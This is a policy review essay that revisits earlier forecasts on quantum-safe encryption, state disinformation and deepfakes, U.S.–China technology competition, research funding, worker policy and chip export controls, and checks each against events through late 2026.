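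The estimated size of a useful quantum computer has fallen much faster than the hardware has grown. Matheny wrote that one would need "several thousand qubits", without specifying which kind. That number is reasonable for logical qubits, but a year later Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million physical ones, nearly 280,000 times as many as the largest machine had in 2018. The table compares later designs. *Brace for impact* (2025) attributes Gidney's lower estimate to more efficient arithmetic, denser storage of idle qubits and a way to supply the hardest operations with fewer resources. The figures for Pinnacle, a later design, come partly from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), and the last estimate is from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026).

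| Estimate for breaking RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Machine assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting qubits, each linked to four neighbors |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Several days | Much the same |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting qubits, each linked to ten others |
| Cat qubits, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits that rarely suffer one of the two main kinds of error |

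The smaller machines may not be easier to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* notes that the Pinnacle design needs complicated wiring and codes that researchers have not simulated extensively, and that a larger machine with simpler parts might be easier to make. Today's devices have a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits. Still, anyone who judged progress by counting qubits, as Matheny did in 2018, would have missed most of it.

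His forecast about the order of events has held so far. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, and no quantum computer can yet break RSA-2048. Web browsers switched quickly, but governments have been slower. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an executive order Trump signed in June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to finish switching. Their most important systems must use the new methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031.

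In December 2026 a threat that Matheny had not considered put that schedule in doubt. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move at once, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Many people took the announcement as a sign that AI had broken the internet's encryption. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said that there was no evidence of this, but that businesses should move quickly anyway.

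On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed part of the story. Researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not say which systems are affected. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new standards. They also said they planned to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

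Matheny had wanted the rate of progress in quantum computing to determine when the government stopped refining the new encryption and accepted its drawbacks. That test now looks too narrow, because the new standards may also need watching. Most of them rely on mathematical structures called lattices. Matishak and Martin report that, just before the government's warning, Anthropic published separate work that it said lowered its long-term confidence in some of these structures, though the work had no practical consequences for current systems.

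### Three approaches to disinformation

Information operations are efforts by a state to influence or disrupt another country's decisions by manipulating information, especially online. Jared Cohen, who ran Alphabet's research unit Jigsaw, includes digital paramilitaries in his classification of the methods. These are fake people whom operators build up over months or years. Russia's Internet Research Agency invented a conservative American blogger called Jenn Abrams, and *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* quoted her. The agency's staff had daily quotas of two or three political posts, five nonpolitical posts and 100 comments.

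The second tactic Cohen describes is "patriotic trolling", in which governments or their supporters harass critics. At the peak of one campaign, bots sent the Turkish journalist Selin Girit dozens of rape threats a minute. Cohen also describes bots that repeat messages to make ten people look like 10,000, and fake news, which he thinks people write mostly for advertising money. He acknowledges that nobody can measure how much fake news influences people. Buyers could get 100,000 fake followers for $700, and a complex propaganda campaign for under $10,000.

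His main advice is to send experts to Ukraine, where Russia tries out its methods first. This was good advice, but he asks very little of the platforms. He discusses Facebook and Twitter throughout but never mentions YouTube or Google's search engine, which his employer owned. Laura Rosenberger criticizes Google for not sending anyone to a Senate hearing on the subject.

Rosenberger wants governments to expose foreign operations, teach people to recognize them and coordinate the agencies that deal with them. She opposes policing content, partly to protect free speech and partly because much of the material isn't false. Russian accounts often argued both sides of a dispute to inflame it. She wants platforms to target behavior instead, such as running coordinated networks of fake accounts, which usually breaks the platforms' own rules.

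Eric Rosenbach and Katherine Mansted agree with much of this, including exposure, disclosure of who pays for political advertisements, labels on bots and a national data protection law. They also want platforms to change algorithms that reward controversy, which they call "technically uncomplicated" without explaining how to do it. They go further on deterrence. Rosenberger proposes sanctions, while they want the president to declare that any information attack will bring a counterattack, which "should always include some aspect of an incisive information operation". Rosenbach and Mansted expect authoritarian governments to fear such operations most, because those governments depend on controlling what their citizens read.

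Their own analysis gives a reason to doubt it. They explain that Moscow and Beijing attack partly because they already believe that democracies use the internet to undermine them. American counterattacks would confirm that belief. In a footnote they also admit that the United States lacked important capabilities for such operations and would probably need a new task force drawn from the intelligence agencies and the military.

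Washington has since tried something similar. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had secretly used fake accounts to disparage China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines, a US ally, during the pandemic. Officials saw this as a response to Chinese claims that the United States had brought the virus to China. The campaign risked harming Filipinos by discouraging them from getting vaccinated, and there's no sign that it deterred Beijing. Because it was covert, it doesn't test the public threat that Rosenbach and Mansted proposed.

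The evidence for milder deterrence is not much better. Rosenberger credits French warnings to Moscow with helping to protect the 2017 election, but Rosenbach and Mansted describe a huge leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign just before the vote, which the warnings did not prevent. The campaign's quick statement blaming hackers seems to be what helped, which supports the case for exposure.

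### Deepfakes and automated personas

Rosenbach and Mansted expected convincing fake video within months or years, and Cohen imagined a forgery that could disrupt an election. Days before Ireland's presidential vote in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won by a wide margin. The technology arrived roughly as they predicted, but this forgery had little visible effect. All three chapters treat deepfakes mainly as a weapon for foreigners and criminals. But also in October 2025, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader.

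Rosenbach and Mansted were not very worried about the long term because they expected certificates to show which recordings were genuine. Such certificates now exist, but platforms often ignore them. When *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with such a certificate to eight platforms in October 2025, only one told users that the video was artificial.

Rosenbach and Mansted's prediction that bots would become hard to recognize seems to have held up better. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum, some under invented identities, such as that of a trauma counselor. Most users learned of the experiment only when the moderators revealed it in April 2025. The law they proposed, which would make companies label the bots they can reasonably identify, would miss accounts like these.

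They also expected messages tailored to each person's weaknesses to be the most effective. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalizing a chatbot's arguments made little difference. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, but the more persuasive models were less accurate.

### What became of the proposals

Congress passed few of the laws these authors wanted, but it created some of the offices they wanted. The second Trump administration closed several of those offices in 2025.

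| Proposal | Who proposed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules for online political ads | Both chapters | The Honest Ads Act never passed; Facebook and Google set up their own ad archives |
| Labels on bots | Both chapters | No federal law; a California law took effect in 2019 |
| National data protection law | Both chapters | Broad bills failed in 2022 and 2024; a narrower 2024 law stops data brokers from selling sensitive data to adversary countries |
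| Election security standards | Rosenberger | The Secure Elections Act never passed; Congress gave states money instead |
| Mandatory sanctions for interference | Rosenberger | The DETER Act she supported never passed |
| White House coordinator on foreign interference | Rosenberger | The defense law of August 2018 required one |
| Intelligence center for hybrid threats | Rosenberger | A similar center opened in 2022; the director of national intelligence announced its breakup in August 2025 |

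In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force that Rosenberger had wanted to work more closely with technology companies. Rosenberger had also twice quoted Marco Rubio, then a senator, on the danger of foreign manipulation. In April 2025, as Secretary of State, Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, saying it had helped censor Americans.

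Rosenberger wanted to target behavior instead of content because she foresaw the conflict with free speech. That approach did not protect the offices, because critics objected to officials contacting platforms about Americans' posts at all. She also wanted outside researchers to have more data, but they lost access. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and the next year Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track how posts spread on Facebook.

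## Competing with China: research, openness and workers

The chapters in Bitounis and Price's volume treat China as the main challenger to American technology but differ on how to respond. John Deutch, an MIT chemist and former director of central intelligence, wrote the chapter on Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that picked out ten industries, including robotics, aircraft, electric vehicles and medicine. He thinks China will inevitably become more innovative as its economy matures, and that the United States should respond mainly by improving its own performance.

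### How innovative was China?

Deutch accepts that Chinese theft of technology is extensive. He cites an estimate that stolen intellectual property costs the American economy $225 billion to $600 billion a year, although the estimate is not limited to Chinese theft. But he complains that hardly anyone says China would have advanced far without stealing. He later undercuts this point by writing, to justify limits on Chinese investment, that China's progress depends "to a significant degree" on illicit transfers.

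His main evidence is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that growth in the inputs does not explain. He calculates it as

ΔA/A = ΔQ/Q − αΔK/K − βΔL/L − γΔR/R

where A is productivity, Q is output, K is capital, L is hours worked and R is the stock of knowledge from research. The Greek letters are the weights of the three inputs. Suppose output grows by 6 percent. If capital grows by 10 percent with a weight of 0.4, it accounts for 4 points of that. If labor and knowledge account for half a point each, the remaining 1 percent is productivity growth.

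By this measure China was at less than half the American level but was improving faster. Deutch concludes that capital had driven most of China's growth so far, but that the United States still had reason to worry. However, a country that starts far behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others invented. Deutch also finds most studies of this kind unconvincing. He notes that productivity figures would not reflect how much convenience customers gained when Netflix replaced the trip to the video store.

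Productivity growth was also a poor guide to industrial success. In 2020 Loren Brandt and colleagues estimated that China's productivity growth had slowed from 2.8 percent a year before the global financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after it. Yet China came to dominate solar manufacturing in that decade.

Deutch uses solar power as an example of how the two countries would divide the work. Chinese companies made panels cheaply because of their scale and supply chains, while Americans developed advanced technology and the production equipment that Chinese factories imported. He expected this to last for at least another decade. But by 2022 the International Energy Agency found that the world's ten top suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment were all in China, and the Chinese company LONGi has since set efficiency records for a new type of cell. Companies that make most of the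 world's panels have many chances to learn how to improve them, but Deutch had treated manufacturing and invention as separate strengths.

Made in China 2025 had mixed results. By 2025 China led the world in electric vehicles, batteries and shipbuilding, and in 2024 its factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. China did worse where it had to match a few very specialized foreign suppliers. Chinese chipmakers still could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, and the country's new C919 airliner flew with Western engines.

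### Protecting technology while keeping universities open

Deutch wants trade talks with China to cover market access, investment and technology transfer as well as tariffs. He also wants Washington to document each theft, confront China with it and penalize the companies responsible. In key technologies, Chinese investors would have to register their stakes and could not own an American company outright. Any company with a Chinese majority owner would need an independent board to monitor what technology went abroad.

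Washington was already tightening these rules. In August 2018, the month of the workshop, Donald Trump signed a law that let the government's investment-screening committee review minority stakes. Chinese direct investment had also fallen, from $46 billion in 2016 to $5 billion in 2018, according to *Innovation and National Security* (2019), a Council on Foreign Relations task force report on the same problem. The task force attributes most of the fall to Beijing's own limits on money leaving the country.

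Deutch opposes new restrictions on universities, such as government review of research before publication or limits on which projects foreign students may join. He thinks officials would judge the risks badly, professors would enforce the rules poorly, and fewer foreign students would come. About 30 percent of science and engineering workers in the United States were foreign. He calls the risk of losing technology "minor" compared with the harm from restrictions, but doesn't estimate either. Deutch had been MIT's provost, and the Energy Department had recently asked MIT to bar foreign graduate students from working on one of the department's grants.

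Later events partly supported his worry. The Justice Department's China Initiative, begun in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, also led to charges against academics. Prosecutors charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021 with hiding ties to China, then dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. The number of Chinese students in the United States fell from about 370,000 in 2018–19 to 266,000 in 2024–25, although the pandemic and improved universities in China probably explain part of the decline.

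His fifth policy is to increase American innovation "dramatically", especially in manufacturing. He is surprisingly vague here. He admires the clear goals in China's plan and complains that Washington has nothing comparable, but he doesn't want a single national strategy. He proposes a council, a commission and a review of regulations, and gives no budget.

### From federal grant to product

Isaacson, the biographer and historian, attributes American innovation to the innovation triangle, which he credits largely to Vannevar Bush, the head of military research during the Second World War. In 1945 Bush urged the government to keep paying for basic science by funding universities and companies instead of building large laboratories of its own. By 1965 the Pentagon supplied 23 percent of federal funding for university science, almost twice the share of the National Science Foundation (NSF).

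Google is one of Isaacson's examples. In 1994 the NSF and other agencies started a program to make digital libraries easier to search, and Stanford received a grant. Larry Page, a graduate student on the project, built a program called BackRub that followed and recorded links across the web. He and a fellow student, Sergey Brin, used the links to rank pages. Their method, PageRank, counts each link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that rank highly themselves. They founded Google in 1998. Stanford owned the patent and licensed it to the company in exchange for shares, which the university later sold for $336 million. Isaacson says the library program paid both students' tuition, but Brin had a separate NSF fellowship.

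A famous success can't show how often public research produces useful results. The Council on Foreign Relations task force offers better evidence, a 2019 study which found that nearly a third of recent American patents relied on federally funded science. Deutch cites failures that Isaacson leaves out, such as the Clinch River nuclear reactor and the FutureGen carbon-capture plant. These projects were meant to prove that a technology could work commercially, so their failure doesn't weaken the case for basic research. But it fits Deutch's point that the least understood part of innovation is how new knowledge raises productivity, and a larger research budget may not fix that.

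Isaacson warns that federal research and development spending fell from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 1976 to below 0.8 percent by 2016. He says things were "getting even worse", citing 15 percent cuts that the Trump administration and House Republicans had proposed. He doesn't mention that in March 2018 Congress had passed the largest increase in research funding in nearly a decade.

### Two ways to count research spending

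Two other comparisons in the volume seem to conflict. Ash Carter puts the Pentagon's research and development spending at $80 billion a year, more than twice the combined total for Google, Microsoft and Apple. John Dowdy and Chandru Krishnamurthy report that the top five American defense companies spent $6.3 billion on research and development in 2017, while Google, Facebook, Intel, Microsoft and IBM spent $56.3 billion.

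The figures measure different things. Carter counts government spending, much of which goes to defense companies to develop particular weapons, while Dowdy and Krishnamurthy count only what companies invest from their own funds. According to their chart's title, the defense industry invests "five times less", which is true as a share of revenue (2.8 percent against 14.7 percent), but in dollars the gap is nearly ninefold.

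Carter's comparison was also going out of date. The three companies in it spent about $36 billion in 2016 and about $50 billion in 2018, when he gave the lecture. By 2024 they were spending roughly $110 billion, and the Pentagon nearly $150 billion.

### Will workers support an open economy?

Pritzker, who was Barack Obama's commerce secretary, and Alden make a political argument for helping workers. In their view, people who lose jobs to trade or machines and get little help will vote against openness, and such votes helped elect Trump. The resulting restrictions drive away the immigrants and foreign customers that American technology companies need.

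*Technology and National Security* includes proposals for more federal spending on AI research, and quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee's view that doubling it would be "a good start". Workers would own lifelong training accounts, to which employers and the government would contribute. Benefits such as sick leave and pensions would follow people from job to job. Foreign science graduates would find it easier to stay, since immigrants had founded more than half of the 87 American start-ups worth over $1 billion in 2016. The United States would also rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among countries around the Pacific that Trump left in 2017.

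The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that this help would change votes. Pritzker and Alden themselves say that polls show little public support for tariffs or sharp limits on immigration, so Trump's victory must have had other causes too. Since 1962, the government had also offered retraining to workers displaced by imports. They don't discuss that program, and a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that after four years, participants were earning less than similar workers.

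The case for portable benefits relies partly on an estimate that 16 percent of Americans worked as contractors, temporary staff or in similar arrangements. In June 2018 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated the share at 10 percent, slightly lower than in 2005, and the economists who produced the higher figure later revised it down. The better argument is that fewer than 40 percent of part-time workers had the full range of benefits, which is a problem whether or not gig work is growing.

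Farrell reports that in the JPMorgan Chase Institute's sample of 2.3 million families, the share earning money through online platforms in a given quarter rose from 0.3 percent in early 2013 to 1.6 percent in early 2018. Drivers' average monthly earnings fell by 53 percent from 2014 to 2018, but she doesn't say how much of this came from lower pay and how much from shorter hours. Most drivers worked in three or fewer months of the year. She concludes that platform earnings usually supplement other income.

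She worries less about a shortage of jobs than about a shortage of good ones. Labor's share of American income fell from 66 percent in 1947 to 58 percent in 2016. In the 1980s, 8.2 percent of workers moved into newly created kinds of job, compared with 0.5 percent in the 2000s. Like Pritzker and Alden, she wants people to retrain throughout their lives. But one of her own examples suggests how hard this could be, since 7,157 of the more than 154,000 people who signed up for MIT's first free online course passed.

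Farrell also cites the best-known forecast in this debate, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk from computers. They and other researchers judged whether machines could do 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended those judgments to 702 occupations using features such as the need for dexterity or persuasion. Farrell gives the period as the next ten to twenty years, but Frey and Osborne wrote only "perhaps a decade or two". They estimated what machines could do, not how many jobs would disappear. The Council on Foreign Relations task force cites both their figure and an OECD estimate of 9 percent.

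Job losses had come nowhere near the larger forecast by late 2026. The November jobs report put unemployment at 4.0 percent, about the same as when Farrell wrote. The unemployment rate can miss displacement, because people who lose a job often take a worse one, but employment in individual occupations also fits the forecast poorly. Frey and Osborne gave heavy-truck drivers a 79 percent chance of automation, yet the number of drivers grew from about 1.6 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2024. Telemarketing, which they put at 99 percent, did lose more than half its jobs. Low-wage workers did better than Farrell feared. Their pay grew fastest after the pandemic, and David Autor and colleagues found that this reversed about a third of the rise in wage inequality since 1980. They attribute the gains to a tight labor market, not to the policies Farrell wanted.

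Washington adopted little of the workers' program. Congress let the retraining scheme for displaced workers lapse in 2022. It created no lifelong training accounts, although since July 2026 federal student grants have covered some job-training courses as short as eight weeks. Portable benefits are still mostly limited to state experiments. On immigration, Pritzker and Alden predicted that Trump would force nearly 150,000 spouses of skilled workers out of their jobs, but his first administration never finished the rule that would have done so. In September 2025, his second administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the main work visa for graduates.

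### Can free trade work with China?

Carter says rules-based free trade was "destined to fail with communist China" because Beijing can combine political, military and economic pressure in ways Washington can't. Pritzker and Alden want larger trade agreements and a stronger World Trade Organization (WTO) to hold China to common rules.

They are closer on the TPP than this suggests, since China was not a member. As defense secretary in 2015, Carter called passing it "as important to me as another aircraft carrier". A country can doubt that Beijing will follow trade rules and still want to write them with its neighbors. The real dispute is over the WTO, which never got a fair test. The United States blocked new judges for its appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019.

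Tariffs did not solve the problem either. In January 2020 China promised to buy much more from the United States, but Chad Bown calculates that it bought only 58 percent of the promised total. Joe Biden kept most of Trump's tariffs on China. Trump raised them much further in 2025, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down those he had imposed under emergency powers. China's trade surplus with the world still reached a record of about $1.2 trillion in 2025. The United States has not joined the TPP's successor, which Britain joined in 2024 and China has applied to join.

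### Slowing China or speeding up America

Nearly everyone in this debate prefers to make America faster, and they differ mainly on how much to obstruct China as well.

| Source | To slow China | To speed up the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Carter | Limits on Chinese investment, though he thinks them only a partial answer | Public investment in AI; manufacturing institutes shared with companies |
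| Deutch | Controls on Chinese investment; penalties for theft | Faster commercial use of research; more green cards |
| Isaacson | Nothing | Federal money for university research |
| Pritzker and Alden | Nothing beyond enforcing trade rules | AI research, training, skilled immigration and trade |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Narrow export controls, agreed with allies | More research funding, scholarships and green cards |

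The Council on Foreign Relations task force states the common view most clearly: "Slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it." It also gives the figures that Deutch and Isaacson leave out. It proposes raising federal research and development spending from 0.7 to 1.1 percent of GDP, or from $146 billion to about $230 billion a year. The government would also fund up to 25,000 undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 graduate fellowships in science and engineering.

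The task force cites satellites as a warning about export controls. Washington tightly restricted sales of space technology to China, which became a space power anyway. American companies' share of the commercial satellite business fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 40 percent by 2018. Other causes may explain some of that fall, but export controls clearly have limits when other suppliers ignore them.

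None of the report's three additional or dissenting statements rejects its main argument. DJ Patil, the government's former chief data scientist, wants more money for the national laboratories. Raj Shah, who used to run the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, wants to reopen military bases near technology centers so that engineers and soldiers meet. The economist Laura Tyson urges "extreme caution" about separating the American and Chinese economies and wants joint research with China on climate change. She also wants the United States or its allies to make the most critical technologies themselves, which would require some of the separation she warns about.

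### What Washington did by late 2026

Congress came closest to this program in July 2022, when it passed the CHIPS and Science Act. The law authorized $17.8 billion for the NSF in 2026, but an authorization only permits spending, and Congress provided about $8.75 billion. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) criticizes such laws for giving the agency new duties without the money to carry them out. He also finds that the congressional committees that set the NSF's budget kept defending the agency as it lost standing with the White House.

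The House and Senate were still far apart on the 2027 budget in November. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators backed a 20 percent cut to the NSF, while the Senate's draft offered a modest increase. Temporary funding runs out on December 11. Even the Senate's version would leave federal research funding far below 1.1 percent of GDP.

The same 2022 law set aside $39 billion for chip factory subsidies that none of the contributors discussed here had proposed. Deutch had warned that governments are poor at managing big commercial projects, and the record so far is mixed. The subsidies produced one clear success in Arizona, where the Taiwanese company TSMC now makes advanced chips. But Intel has delayed its large Ohio project into the 2030s, and in August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's grants into a stake of about 10 percent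 in the company.

Export controls have become the main way of slowing China, but Washington has applied them inconsistently. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). That December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve those sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July 2026 he told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal", as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

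In November the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from renting powerful chips abroad, while Washington was approving some sales of such chips to China. Chinese companies had been able to rent time abroad on chips they could not legally buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia*, 2026). The new rule restricts chip sales to outside data centers in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

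Deutch thought it very unlikely that China would dominate the United States in AI, and it hasn't. American companies had the strongest models in late 2026. But Chinese companies were only months behind, and they made the best models that anyone could download and run.
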